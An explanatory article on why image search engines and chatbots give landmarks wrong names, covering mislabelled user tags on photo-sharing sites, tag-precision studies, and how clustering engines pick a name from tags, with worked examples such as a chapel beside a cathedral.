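# Mislabelled web photos and wrong landmark names in image search

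## How image search names a building, and how it gets the name wrong

Landmark recognition is the task of naming the individual building, monument or natural site in a photo. It is narrower than recognising a type of thing. Askew and Araujo (2020), in *Advancing Instance-Level Recognition Research*, contrast the answer "Arc de Triomphe de l'Étoile, Paris, France" with "arch". Search engines, photo albums and chatbots offer landmark recognition to the public, and they get the names largely from photos that strangers put on the web and the words around them. A photo's metadata is everything stored with it besides its pixels: tags (keywords that a user attaches), title, caption, coordinates and the text of the host page. When the metadata name something other than the building in the frame, a system can match a photo to the right building and still return the wrong name.

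In February 2026 Dan Russell, who writes the blog SearchResearch, was teaching at Yale and photographing the campus. Google Lens, Google's visual search tool, correctly identified the hall of Scroll and Key, a student secret society, from one of his photos. Google's chatbot, Gemini, identified it as the hall of another society, Berzelius, a few streets away. The two buildings look nothing alike, as Russell points out in *Be careful about using image search* (2026): Scroll and Key has obvious striped walls. Lens also correctly identified a photo of the Berkeley College dining hall, but Gemini placed it in Hart House at the University of Toronto and added details about the coats of arms in a "Great West Window". Microsoft's Bing image search returned a dining hall at Emory University for the same photo, and got none of his test photos right.

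Russell thought the Scroll and Key error especially odd because the photo file contained a geotag, the coordinates stored with a photo. A geotag usually records where the camera stood, not where it pointed. It could have ruled out Toronto, but it is less useful for telling apart two buildings a short walk from each other. His test also doesn't show whether Gemini used the coordinates.

An older case comes from Canberra, where Australia's parliament moved from one building to another up the hill. GadgetGuy's *Google Pixel 2 XL smart phone* describes a test of Lens, then a preview feature on Google's phones, on the national library, the high court, several museums and some sculptures. Lens recognised only one photo, a straight-on shot of the entrance to Old Parliament House. It failed on four or five angled shots of the same building, and offered only "Brutalist Architecture" for the high court.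 The reviewer first captioned the match as a proper identification, then added a correction after reading the accompanying text, which described the new Parliament House, at least 500 metres away and out of sight.

The GadgetGuy reviewer tried Lens again the following year, using photos that also had coordinates. Lens placed Old Parliament House in Las Vegas and identified a distinctive private house as the National Portrait Gallery, which is a couple of kilometres away. It eventually named Old Parliament House correctly, and he judged that it had gone from almost useless to very useful on Canberra's landmarks in less than twelve months. He credited more photos and better algorithms, which is a reasonable guess, but he had no way to check it.

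These anecdotes do not show what caused the wrong names. Lens could have confused the two parliaments because people had captioned photos of the old one "Parliament House", because a database linked the right name to the wrong article, or because the software mistook one façade for the other. The user sees the same screen in each case, and neither Russell nor the reviewer ran the tests needed to tell the causes apart.

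A single test is also weak evidence of how well a chatbot identifies buildings. Russell, in SearchResearch's *Answer* (2025), describes a January 2025 test with a photo of the El Jebel Shrine in Denver, a brick hall with domes and minaret-like towers. Google's and Bing's image search named it correctly. Microsoft's Copilot returned the Denver Athletic Club, which has brick and arches but no domes. One version of Gemini suggested a medical building in Palo Alto, California, another suggested the Mosque of Ibn Tulun, and a third got it right. A reader who repeated the test got the correct building from Copilot and from Anthropic's Claude, but Claude failed again when Russell retried it.

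### Matching the picture and attaching a name

Image search names a building in two steps. Matching finds stored pictures that show the same thing as the query photo, and naming attaches words to the match. Most of the trouble in this subject comes from treating the two steps as one, although either can fail while the other works.

Google sells software developers a service that lists matching images separately from its guess at what a photo shows. Google Cloud's manual, *Detect Web entities and pages*, prints a sample response for a photo of carnival dancers. The response lists exact copies of the photo elsewhere on the web, partial matches, the pages that carry them, scored topics (with "Carnival in Rio de Janeiro" at the top) and a "best guess" label, "rio carnival 2019 dancers". Google Cloud's technical reference describes that label as "Inferred from similar images on the open web."

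The year in the sample label looks wrong. One of the exact copies is in a blog's upload folder for November 2017, so the photo almost certainly predates the 2019 carnival. The year presumably came from a travel company's guide to Rio Carnival 2019, which is also in the response, or from a similar page. The software found true copies of the picture but took a false detail from the text of web pages. In the same way, it can give a building the name of its neighbour, which is the error that the rest of this account covers.

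### Index, fixed list, or free answer

Systems that name landmarks follow three broad designs, and the wrong name sits in a different place in each.

The design closest to ordinary search compares a query photo against an index, a stored collection of labelled photos. A neural network first turns every photo into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar images get similar lists. The system embeds the query photo and retrieves the index photos with the closest embeddings. This is fast, but an embedding of the whole image discards much of the spatial arrangement. Askew and Araujo therefore describe a further stage, which re-ranks the top results using features of small regions and their positions. This stage often uses geometric verification, which checks that matching points in two photos fit one consistent change of viewpoint. Photos of two similar Gothic towers may match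 in the first stage but fail this check because the windows do not line up.

Image search can match photos of a building without using any text. It then takes the name from whatever the index holds for the closest matches. If those photos are mislabelled, better matching won't correct the error and may return the wrong name more reliably.

Lens, as Google describes it, mainly follows this design. It compares objects in the picture with other images and ranks those images by similarity and relevance. The ranking may also use "words, language, and other metadata on the image's host site", so the text around a web photo can affect which match comes first as well as what the user reads beside it. Google does not disclose how much weight it gives the text.

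Lens often generates several candidates and sometimes shows only one. In Google's example, Lens scores a dog as 95% German shepherd and 5% corgi, and might show the user only the shepherd. With a building, this could hide the correct name if it ranked second. If the user consents, Lens also uses location, so in Paris it favours the Eiffel Tower over a lookalike elsewhere. Location would help with a parliament in Las Vegas, but much less with two halls in the same part of New Haven. The investigative group Bellingcat warns in its guide *Google Lens* that the tool does not always work, especially on less well-known landmarks.

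A classifier is a neural network that can only return names from a fixed list. It is trained on millions of named photos, and software adjusts the network until its outputs agree with those names. Given a new photo, it computes a score for every name on the list and returns the name with the highest score. The information from the training photos is spread across the network's numerical weights, so there is no stored record to correct, and fixing a wrong name usually requires more training.

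*Google Landmarks Dataset v2* (Weyand, Araujo and colleagues, 2020) describes a public collection with such a list, covering about 203,000 landmarks in 4.1 million training photos. Weyand and colleagues queried Google's database of entities for terms such as "tourist attractions", followed each result to its Wikipedia article and then to the matching category on Wikimedia Commons (Wikipedia's media archive), and downloaded the photos. They labelled every photo with the name of its category. The collection also includes an index of 762,000 photos, so it serves both designs.

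Weyand and colleagues score recognition with micro average precision (µAP), which later results in this account also use. The evaluator sorts all predictions by confidence, highest first, and computes

µAP = (1/M) × Σ P(i) × rel(i)

where M is the number of query photos that show a known landmark, P(i) is the share of correct names among the top i predictions, and rel(i) is 1 if prediction i is correct and 0 if not. Results usually appear on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a system receives two landmark photos and one photo of a dog, names both landmarks correctly, and also gives the dog a landmark's name. If the dog is its least confident answer, the score is 100. If the dog is its most confident answer, the score falls to 58, with exactly the same names on the screen. The measure punishes confident wrong names, which is what Russell complained about.

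The third design is a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together and can match them or answer questions about a picture. Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude all work this way. Such a model needs no index or fixed list and writes its answer as text, so there are no separate records of matching and naming for an outsider to inspect.

Recent work suggests that vision-language models fail more often at identifying what a picture shows than at recalling facts about it. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave four of these models 1,257 questions that required knowledge about something shown in an image. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from misidentifying the thing pictured. When the researchers supplied its name, the models answered 84.9% of those failed questions correctly. In one example, the model's written reasoning described a brick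 campus with a white domed stadium and identified it as the University of Northern Iowa. The stadium was the Carrier Dome, at Syracuse University.

Resemblance between buildings explains many of these errors, even without a mislabelled photo. *Tanawpamana* (De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti, 2026) tested seven models on Philippine heritage sites, with four options per question. The images had no captions or embedded metadata, so the models had to go by appearance. When the wrong options came from other categories, such as a bridge against a church, scores ranged from 90.0% to 99.2%. When they came from the same category, scores ranged from 58.5% to 92.9%, and only Gemini-3.5-Flash scored above 70%. In the errors that De Leon and colleagues examined by hand, Gemini had mostly chosen a similar-looking site. Each site had only one photo, so some failures may reflect an awkward picture. Still, the result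 suggests considering resemblance first when two buildings look alike, although it is a poor explanation for Scroll and Key.

A wrong name can also lead to further errors, as it did with the false details about Hart House. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* reports that models that got a photo's location wrong often then got its date and photographer wrong too.

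Russell's conclusion that Lens is the best tool and that chatbots are poor at this is too general. Bellingcat compared 24 models on its staff's holiday photos in 2025, and Google's AI Mode did best overall, according to the results republished as GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*. The models had to say where a photo was taken, which is a broader task than naming a building. Only AI Mode correctly placed a photo of a beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Many older models made a neighbour error and answered Scheveningen, another Dutch seaside town, whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier.

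AI Mode combines the designs. According to Google's *Bringing multimodal search to AI Mode*, Lens identifies the objects in a photo and a version of Gemini runs several searches about them. In McHugh-Johnson's *Ask a Techspert* (2026), Dounia Berrada, an engineering director at Google, calls the model the "brain" and the visual search system the "library"; the model determines when to call Lens. A wrong name from such a product could come from the index, the model, or how the model interprets what the index returned.

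### Terms for what goes wrong

A label is the name used as the correct answer for a photo in training, in an index or in a test. Weyand and colleagues use the Wikimedia Commons category as the label.

Label noise means labels that do not match what the photo shows. Weyand and colleagues expect plenty of it, since a landmark's category may also contain floor plans, portraits of the architect and views from the building. Label noise is systematic when it favours one wrong name, as would happen in Canberra if most people who photographed the old building labelled it as the new one. A system that picks the majority name among ten matching photos will still be right if four carry four different wrong names, but it will be wrong if six carry the same wrong name.

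A spurious correlation is an association that holds in the collected data but does not reflect what makes an answer correct. If every stored photo of a town hall came from its Christmas market, market stalls would be correlated with the town hall's name. A model trained on those photos might rely on the stalls because they predict the labels well. The stalls would then be a shortcut, and the model might give the town hall's name to any building behind a row of stalls. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example of a network that recognises cows on grass but fails on a cow at the beach. A test set drawn from the same collection will not expose the problem, because its cows are on grass too.

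Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the photos collected and the photos users will ask the system about. In the collection of Weyand and colleagues, the number of photos per country depends heavily on how active local Wikimedia volunteers are, and 57% of landmarks have ten photos or fewer. A collection of mostly frontal views would be another example, and might explain why Lens recognised Old Parliament House only from straight ahead. Collecting more photos does not by itself remove the bias. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

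## What users' tags say about landmark photos

People tag photos for their own reasons. One visitor to Milan tagged a photo of a floor mosaic "Arriving Home", "Dinner With Lia" and "Milan or Bust". Marshall notes in *No Bull, No Spin* (2009) that these tags won't help a stranger who wants pictures of the mosaic, but may work very well for a photographer who remembers dinner with Lia that day. Software that learns landmarks from such photos treats each tag as the name of what the picture shows, so a tag that makes sense to its author can still be a wrong label.

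### How often a landmark's tag is right

The fullest count of how often landmark tags are right is twenty years old. For *To Search or To Label?*, Kennedy, Chang and Kozintsev (2006) collected over 38,000 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr that were tagged with the names of 15 places in New York City. People then checked whether each photo showed the place named in its tag. The researchers wanted to compare recognisers trained on these hand-checked photos with recognisers trained on unchecked web search results. Tag precision is the share of photos with a given tag that show the place it names.

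| Place | Photos with the tag on Flickr, 2006 | Tag precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bronx-Whitestone Bridge | 6 | 1.00 |
| Flatiron Building | 252 | 0.70 |
| Verrazano-Narrows Bridge | 89 | 0.66 |
| Chrysler Building | 1,711 | 0.65 |
| Times Square | 14,136 | 0.56 |
| Statue of Liberty | 6,631 | 0.49 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1,057 | 0.48 |
| Brooklyn Bridge | 8,268 | 0.38 |
| Queensboro Bridge | 267 | 0.38 |
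| Grand Central | 2,085 | 0.37 |
| Columbia University | 1,572 | 0.30 |
| Guggenheim | 5,232 | 0.21 |
| Empire State Building | 9,597 | 0.18 |
| World Trade Center | 4,852 | 0.13 |
| Metropolitan Museum of Art | 2,260 | 0.02 |

On average, photos tagged with a place show that place less often than Kennedy and colleagues' description of "roughly 50/50" suggests. The unweighted mean of their figures is 0.43, and weighting each place by its number of tagged photos lowers it to 0.36. Only five places score above one half, and one of those had six photos.

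*Generating Diverse and Representative Image Search Results for Landmarks* (Kennedy and Naaman, 2008) repeats the rounded figure of about 50% precision for landmark tags, but cites the New York count as its source. A separate, much smaller test gave a roughly similar result. In *How Flickr Helps us Make Sense of the World* (2007), Kennedy, Naaman and colleagues drew ten photos at random for each of ten San Francisco landmark tags, and slightly under half showed a view that someone familiar with the place would recognise. Nobody seems to have repeated the count for landmarks since, and these figures should not be read as error rates for today's web.

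The lowest scores partly reflect a strict test. A photo from New York passed only if it showed the building, so a picture of a painting inside the Metropolitan Museum would fail even though its tag correctly records where the visitor was. This is probably the main reason the museum scored only 0.02. Kennedy and colleagues saw the same habit at two art museums in San Francisco, where users photographed the artworks as well as the buildings. The World Trade Center may have scored only 0.13 because the towers fell in 2001, before Flickr opened in 2004.

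Low precision leads a system to give a building its neighbour's name only if the label noise is also systematic. If the Brooklyn Bridge figure held for every photo with the tag, about 5,100 of them did not show the bridge. If those photos were of unrelated subjects such as ball games and family dinners, their tags would do little harm to any other landmark. But if a few hundred showed the neighbouring Manhattan Bridge, they might outnumber the photos correctly tagged with that bridge's name. Kennedy and colleagues give examples of photos that did not show the tagged landmark, but no breakdown of what they showed.

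### One mosaic, 603 photos

Counting photos of a landmark by tag misses those that lack the tag. Marshall instead started from the thing photographed, a mosaic of a bull in the floor of the Galleria Vittorio Emanuele II, a shopping arcade in Milan. Visitors spin on a heel on the bull's testicles for luck. In three weeks, she looked through more than 40,000 candidate photos and kept 603 near-identical ones by 427 photographers, judging each by what it showed rather than by its text.

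Of the 603 photos, 191 (32%) had no tags and 242 (40%) had no caption. Only ten or eleven had no title (her table and text differ by one), but another 65 had what looked like a camera's filename as the title, so about one photo in eight had no descriptive title. The true share of untagged photos is probably higher than 32%, because she found 540 of the photos through word searches, which rarely turn up photos with no words attached.

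She then compared the wording of the 476 photos that had at least some English text. Each percentage below is a share of the photos that had that kind of text.

| Word | In tags | In titles | In captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 85% | 27% | 31% |
| Galleria | 26% | 22% | 24% |
| bull | 25% | 42% | 65% |
| luck | 9% | 26% | 51% |

Captions described the picture best, followed by titles. Tags mostly gave the city and the country. Of the 66 photos with exactly two tags, 26 were tagged "Milan" and "Italy". Marshall concludes that tags may be less effective than titles and captions for describing and finding images. But captions were also the most likely to be missing, and photos without tags did not reliably have good captions.

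Tag sets, titles and captions all did poorly at naming the building, and roughly three quarters of them left out the Galleria. Captions can also mislead. One called the mosaic "Turin's Bull", a reasonable name because the bull is Turin's emblem. Marshall counts "Turin" as part of the story behind the mosaic, but software looking for a place name could easily put the photo in the wrong city.

### Sensible tags, wrong labels

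Some tags are wrong because users add them in haste. Kennedy and colleagues found basketball games and landmarks in Washington, D.C. among photos tagged with names such as "Brooklyn Bridge" or "Statue of Liberty", and suspected that users had applied one set of tags to a whole batch of photos. The Milan photos suggest that this habit is common. Of the 105 photographers who posted more than one picture of the mosaic, 44% gave every picture the same tags, while 30% repeated the title and 11% repeated the caption. Repeated tags are harmless when every picture shows the same mosaic, but tourists tend to photograph one building and then the one next to it, so a tag meant for the first can easily end up on photos of its neighbours.

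Software adds tags as well. In *Tag Prediction at Flickr*, Boakye, Farfade and colleagues (2016) found that 1.4 million photos in a public collection of about 100 million had the tag "square" because apps such as Instagram attached it automatically. Until September 2023, Wikimedia Commons used a tool that suggested tags from Google's image-recognition service. In *Computer-Aided Tagging on Wikimedia Commons* (Yu and McDonald, 2026), a contributor describes a countryside photo that a user had marked as depicting "green" because the tool suggested it. Such tags are easy to filter out of a list of landmark names, but a real landmark's name on the wrong photo is much harder to spot.

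Users may tag a photo with the name of the building they took it from, even if the photo doesn't show that building. People on the observation deck of the Empire State Building tag their photos "Empire State Building", although the building is unlikely to be in the frame. Their photos show the rest of Midtown, including the Chrysler Building. If these tags are used as labels, pictures of neighbouring buildings get the Empire State Building's name. Kennedy and colleagues found the same problem with Coit Tower in San Francisco, where many photos tagged with the tower's name show the city skyline from the top.

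Photographers also tag parts of a building with the name of the whole building. *Visual Landmark Recognition from Internet Photo Collections* (2014), a study of half a million photos of Paris, gives the example of a door of Notre Dame, which people tag with the cathedral's name because hardly anyone knows what the door is called. For the same reason, tags usually don't include the proper names of windows, murals and sculptures. This is harmless when a user wants to know which building a photo shows. It can even help, because software that matches a photo of the whole cathedral to a photo of the door still gets the right name from the door's tag. The tag is wrong only when the user wants to know about the door.

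The simplest kind of mislabelling, in which people tag a lesser building with the name of a famous one beside it, has the least evidence. Marshall mentions "Duomo", the name of Milan's cathedral, as an example of a nearby place that might appear among the location words for the mosaic. She gives no count, but "Duomo" can have appeared on at most 29 photos, because it was not among the ten most common tag words and the tenth appeared on 29. At least for this mosaic, then, most photos were not tagged with the famous neighbour's name.

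Users may also tag a photo of a small building with the name of something larger because the building's own name isn't available. Commons takes the names for its "depicts" tags from Wikidata, a shared database. One of the 16 Commons contributors whom Yu and McDonald interviewed had uploaded a photo of a kindergarten that had no Wikidata entry. He tagged the photo with the name of the city and expected someone who knew the place to refine the tag. Anyone who downloaded the data before then would have got the city as the label. Another contributor complained that someone had tagged his photo of a tree as depicting Seattle.

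These interviews do not give an error rate, and they may not apply to Weyand and colleagues' collection, which took its labels from Commons categories rather than "depicts" tags. The contributor with the tree photo said there was firm agreement that categories should be as precise as possible, but nothing close to agreement on "depicts" tags.

Variant spellings cause a less obvious problem, because they split the votes for the correct name. The Paris study lists some 40 forms of "Musée d'Orsay", including "musee d'orsey", "museo orsay" and "museumdorsay", and the naming methods of the time treated each as a separate tag. *Image Classification and Retrieval from User-Supplied Tags* (Izadinia, Farhadi and colleagues, 2014) reports that tags on other Flickr photos included translations, such as "gato" for "cat", and names split in two, such as "New" and "York". A misspelling is rarely the name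 of another building, but it can still help a wrong name win. If 60 people name the right museum but divide evenly among six spellings, and 20 people name the building next door in one spelling, the wrong name gets the most votes.

### Where the camera stood

Coordinates are an imperfect check on a tag because they usually mark the camera's position. In the Flickr data that Kennedy and colleagues used for San Francisco, some marked the photographed object instead. According to Kennedy and Naaman, a camera or other device recorded some of the coordinates and users entered others by hand, which probably explains the mixture. The coordinates alone don't show whether they mark the camera or the object.

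The distance between the camera and the landmark matters most when buildings are close together. A photographer often has to cross the street to fit a whole façade into the frame, and the photo's coordinates may then be closer to the building opposite. The distance is even greater for large landmarks. Photos tagged "Golden Gate Bridge" fall into several separate areas on the map because people photograph the bridge from different viewpoints.

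Coordinates did help in the San Francisco test. When Kennedy and colleagues drew photos only from areas where a landmark's tag was unusually common, the share of recognisable views rose by 30%. That kind of filter removes a basketball game in another city, but not a photo of the skyline taken from Coit Tower, because the tag and the coordinates both match the tower even though it isn't in the picture.

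### What people leave out

Missing names are more common than wrong ones, at least on Flickr. Boakye and colleagues, who were building Flickr's own tagging system, found that missing labels were the most common kind of noise in user data. Izadinia and colleagues measured how often tags were missing in 269,642 Flickr photos that students had annotated for 81 ordinary concepts such as cats, clouds and streets. When a concept applied to a photo, the uploader had used it as a tag only 38% of the time, with rates ranging from 2% for "person" to 94% for "cat".

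When a tag was present, it was true 62% of the time, though neither this figure nor the ones below are about landmarks. Uploaders added any particular false tag to only about 1% of the photos it didn't fit, but almost all of the 81 concepts don't fit a given photo, so these rare errors add up. About 65% of the first and second tags in a photo's list were accurate, compared with about 35% of tags in twentieth place or later. The students' annotations also contain errors, and some tags counted as false only because of a difference in meaning, such as "cat" on a photo of a tiger.

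More recently, *CLIP the Landscape* (2025) also found incomplete tagging, but it didn't measure the problem for landmarks either. It tested automatic tagging on Geograph, a crowdsourced collection of landscape photos, with 49 tags for types of scenery. When the predicted tags differed from the original ones, it was often because the original tagging was incomplete.

These omissions follow a pattern, because people tend to mention what seems important in a picture and leave out the rest. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) call this tendency human reporting bias in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*. A person may mention a bicycle in one photo and ignore it in another where it is incidental. People call a scooter yellow but rarely say the same of bananas, because bananas are usually yellow. Misra and colleagues compared the captions of a large set of photos with separate, complete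 lists of the objects in them. The captions mentioned the most neglected type of object only about half as often as it appeared.

A recogniser trained directly on such tags learns what people would say about a photo, which is a different thing from what the photo shows. Misra and colleagues separate the two. For a given photo and a given name, their model amounts to

P(tagged) = P(tagged | shown) × P(shown) + P(tagged | not shown) × P(not shown)

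where P(shown) is the probability that the thing is in the picture, and the two conditional probabilities describe the tagger's habits. Training data supply only the left-hand side, so the software has to estimate the rest. It partly succeeded. On 73 types of object with complete labels, the score for ranking photos by what they showed rose from 63.7 to 66.8 out of 100, while a model trained on the true labels reached 76.3. Modelling the bias thus recovered about a quarter of what the incomplete captions had cost.

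Collecting more captions doesn't supply details that everyone leaves out. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) estimates from hand-checked samples that only 0.1% of captions in LAION-2B, a very large collection of web images and captions, express a spatial relation visible in the image. A caption that names both a cathedral and the hall beside it will therefore almost never indicate which is on the left.

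Omissions and stray tags can make the wrong name more common than the right one, even when few people make a mistake. Suppose 100 people photograph a modest hall beside a cathedral, with only the hall in the frame. Sixty name neither building, 15 tag the hall by name, and 25 have tagged their whole album with the cathedral's name. In the formula's terms, P(tagged | shown) is 0.15 for the hall, and P(tagged | not shown) is 0.25 for the cathedral. A recogniser that fits these tags closely will rank the cathedral above the hall, although three quarters of the photographers didn't use the cathedral's name. A check like the one in New York would barely detect the problem. If 5,000 photos carry the cathedral's tag and only those 25 are wrong, the tag's precision is 0.995.

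## How a photo cluster gets its neighbour's name

A photo cluster is a set of photos that software groups together because they appear to show the same thing. A search engine can pool the tags that many people gave the photos in a cluster, so one person's irrelevant tag, such as "Dinner With Lia", has little effect. But pooling doesn't help when many people mistag photos in the same way. If enough visitors to a small building tag their whole album with the name of the famous one next door, the software may give the famous name to the small building's cluster. Later photos of the small building that match the cluster will also get that name.

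*Tour the World* (Zheng, Buddemeier and colleagues, 2009) describes an early, well-documented Google engine that found landmarks around the world, collected photos of them and named them, without anyone drawing up a list first. Yagnik (2009) announced the work for Google in *A new landmark in computer vision*, stressing that it was a research paper and not a product. Neural networks have since replaced much of the engine's original methods, but Google Cloud's "best guess" labels still come from similar images on the web.

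### From coordinates to a name

The engine started with about 20 million geotagged photos from two photo-sharing sites, Picasa and Panoramio. It grouped them by location, repeatedly merging the groups whose average positions were closest together. It kept a group only if enough different people had uploaded its photos. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a new house, which should not count as a landmark just because its owner posts many pictures of it.

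A group on the map could still contain several neighbouring buildings, so the engine grouped the photos again by appearance. It picked out distinctive points in each photo, such as the corners of windows, searched other photos for points with similar surroundings, and applied geometric verification to the matches. To judge whether a match was an accident, it computed

P(at least m matches by chance) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = m to n

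where n is the number of points in the matching region, m is the number that matched, and p is the chance that a single point matches by accident. If p is 0.1 and 10 of 20 points match, the probability of an accident is about seven in a million. The less likely the accident, the shorter the distance that the engine set between the two pictures.

The engine then joined everything connected by short distances, so a photo could enter a cluster by matching just one member. This could merge the clusters of neighbouring buildings, because a wide shot of a chapel and a cathedral matches photos of both. The engine reduced this risk by clustering the matching regions of photos instead of whole photos. Two regions of the same photo counted as close only if they overlapped or nearly did, so a chapel on the left and a cathedral on the right could stay in separate clusters.

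To name a visual cluster, the engine took the tags of all its photos, dropped uninformative words, and used the most frequent remaining word or phrase. Zheng and colleagues argue that tourists are willing to put effort into tagging their own photos with landmark names, and that a tag is rarely wrong when the photos that share it look alike and lie close together.

But photos of a chapel that carry the cathedral's name can meet all three conditions. They look alike because they show the same chapel, they lie close together, and they share a tag because visitors tagged whole albums. Requiring several uploaders doesn't help when many visitors tag this way. That requirement also applied only to the cluster. Zheng and colleagues describe no similar one for the name, so a visitor with many photos could apparently count many times towards the choice of name.

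Only 2,240 landmarks got their names this way. The engine also extracted 7,315 candidate names from the travel site Wikitravel, entered each into Google Image Search, and looked for visual clusters among the first 200 results. It found clusters for 3,246 of the names. The two lists shared 174 landmarks, so together they covered 5,312 landmarks in 144 countries.

In the Wikitravel half, the name came before the photos, so it did not depend on a vote among tags. A cluster could still get its neighbour's name through the search results. If most of the pictures returned for the chapel's name showed the cathedral, the cathedral's pictures would be stored under the chapel's name. Zheng and colleagues show a related failure for Mayapan, in Mexico, where the search returned enough maps to form a cluster of their own.

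### What the tests measured

Zheng and colleagues tested the engine on 728 photos of 124 landmarks. They took the photos from results 201 to 300 of Google Image Search, just beyond the 200 results the engine had used, and considered them challenging because lighting, scale and clutter varied widely. The engine named 417 of the photos, 337 correctly and 80 wrongly, and left the other 311 unnamed. This means 80.8% of the names it gave were right, and 46.3% of all the photos got the right name.

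Yagnik's announcement reported "80% accuracy", which leaves out the unnamed photos, and "more than 50,000 landmarks", nearly ten times the number in the paper. It also mentioned 40 million photos instead of the paper's 20 million, so it may describe a larger version of the engine.

Zheng and colleagues say the wrong names arose because parts of different landmarks look alike, but they do not report how many of the 80 photos got a neighbour's name. Their test was also poorly suited to finding clusters with the wrong name, because they chose the 124 landmarks from the engine's own list. A chapel the engine had stored only as "cathedral" would not have been on that list under its own name.

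A separate check of 1,000 random clusters found 68 bad ones, mostly maps, logos and portraits of people. Filters for faces and for images that were not photographs cut the number to 37. These results are 6.8% and 3.7%, though the paper misprints them as 0.68% and 0.37%. Both rates count clusters of bad pictures, so they give little indication of how often a cluster of good pictures had the wrong name.

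The engine also gave a landmark's name to 463 (1.1%) of the 40,510 photos it received from two public collections of mostly everyday objects. It identified a picture of a US flag as the New York Stock Exchange. Its model of the Exchange included a flag, so the match was correct, but the engine wrongly treated the flag as representative of the building. Part of a neighbouring building that often appears at the edge of the frame could cause the same mistake.

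### The chapel and the cathedral

The way software picks a name can mislabel a cluster even when every photo in it shows the same building. Suppose a cluster contains 100 photos, all of a chapel beside a famous cathedral. Visitors tagged 20 of the photos "chapel" and 45 "cathedral", and gave the other 35 no place name. If the software picks the name by counting tags, as Zheng and colleagues did, it names the cluster "cathedral".

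Choosing the most frequent tags also favours broad names. Simon, Snavely and Seitz point out in *Scene Summarization for Online Image Collections* (2007) that the most popular tags in a cluster of photos of the Pantheon may be "italy" and "rome". Zheng and colleagues removed uninformative words in advance to avoid this, but putting "cathedral" on such a list would also remove it from the names of actual cathedrals.

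A better approach is to measure how distinctive a tag is by the share of its uses that fall in this cluster. Suppose people used "chapel" 25 times in the whole collection, 20 of them here, and "cathedral" 9,000 times, 45 of them here. The shares are 0.80 and 0.005, so this method picks "chapel", the right name. Crandall, Backstrom and colleagues (2009), in *Mapping the World's Photos*, used this share to name popular places in a collection of about 35 million Flickr photos, after discarding tags that appeared on fewer than 5% of the photos at a place.

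The plain share can favour a tag that only one person used. Suppose one visitor took six of the 35 photos that have no place name and tagged them "anniversary2005". Nobody else used that tag, so its share is 6 out of 6, and it ranks above "chapel". The 5% minimum doesn't remove it, because six photos are 6% of the cluster.

Simon and colleagues therefore average over users. Their score for a tag t in a cluster c is

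score(c, t) = Σ P(c | t, u) × P(u), summed over all users u

where P(c | t, u) is the share of user u's photos with tag t that fall in the cluster, and P(u) is the share of the whole collection that u took. For someone who never used the tag, they substitute the share of all that person's photos that fall in the cluster. People who didn't use a tag thus contribute the same amount as they would for any other tag they didn't use, and one enthusiast can raise a tag's score by no more than his or her share of the collection.

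To compute this score for the chapel, suppose the collection holds 20,000 photos, ten from each of 2,000 people. Everyone in the cluster except the anniversary visitor took one photo of the chapel. The people who used "cathedral" put it on all ten of their photos, while those who used "chapel" put it on one.

| Tag | Photos in the cluster | Uses in the whole collection | Share of uses in the cluster | Score averaged over users |
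|---|---|---|---|---|
| cathedral | 45 | 9,000 | 0.005 | 0.0050 |
| chapel | 20 | 25 | 0.80 | 0.0140 |
| anniversary2005 | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.0052 |

Each method ranks a different tag first, and only the average over users ranks the chapel first. A tag that nobody used would score 0.005 here, the cluster's share of the whole collection, so the 45 appearances of "cathedral" do not raise its score. If a visitor puts "cathedral" on ten photos, one of them of the chapel, that is no evidence that the word refers to the chapel.

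### When distinctiveness fails

The averaged score works in this example because the visitors were careless. Suppose instead that 45 visitors believed the chapel was the cathedral, and used the tag "cathedral" only on their photo of the chapel. All of their uses of the tag would then fall in the cluster. The score for "cathedral" would rise to about 0.025, well above the 0.014 for "chapel", and the software would pick the wrong name. With the plain share, the software would still pick "chapel", because that measure also counts the thousands of times that other people used "cathedral" elsewhere. Averaging over users protects against one person's private tag, but makes the software more vulnerable to a mistake that many people make separately.

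Both scores also depend on visitors using the right name and on that name being reasonably specific. If the chapel is called St Mary's, and people used that name 5,000 times for churches across the collection, 20 uses here give a plain share of 0.004, just below the cathedral's 0.005. If only four visitors used the name, the 5% minimum would remove it, and if none did, no formula could recover it from the tags.

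Missing names seem to be the more common problem. Simon and colleagues tried their score on 20,000 photos of Rome. Its names for the 18 largest scenes included good ones such as "colosseum" and "trevifountain", but also "pope" and "orange". They concede that for most clusters, accurate tags either do not exist or are too rare to tell apart from the tags of individual users.

Distinctive tags can also name the wrong kind of thing. In *Learning Landmarks by Exploiting Social Media*, Liang, Hsieh and colleagues looked for tags concentrated in a small area, and their candidates for London landmarks included "londonbus" and "guesswherelondon". They removed these by training software to tell from a tag's Wikipedia article whether it named a landmark, a city or something else, and the software was 86% accurate. This filter would still let "cathedral" through, because a cathedral is a landmark.

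Grouping photos by coordinates alone can give a cluster the name of a nearby landmark. *Recognizing Landmarks in Large-Scale Social Image Collections*, by Crandall, Li and colleagues, lists the 100 most photographed spots on Flickr, each about 100 metres in radius, with the most distinctive tag at each. Three spots in London got the name "bigben", including one about 300 metres east of the first, across the Thames. People probably stood there to photograph the clock tower, in which case the tag is right for many of the pictures but wrong for the buildings around the photographer. Software that labelled every photo taken there "bigben" would mislabel pictures of those buildings. Grouping by appearance as well, as Zheng and colleagues did, should prevent much of this.

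### Checking the name against other evidence

The Arc de Triomphe du Carrousel, a small arch beside the Louvre in Paris, is a real case like that of the chapel. In *World-scale Mining of Objects and Events from Community Photo Collections*, Quack, Leibe and Van Gool (2008) collected the word combinations that appeared on at least 15% of the photos in the arch's cluster. These included "museum", "museum louvre", "carrousel" and "arc du triomphe", the last of which could equally refer to the much larger arch at the other end of the Champs-Élysées.

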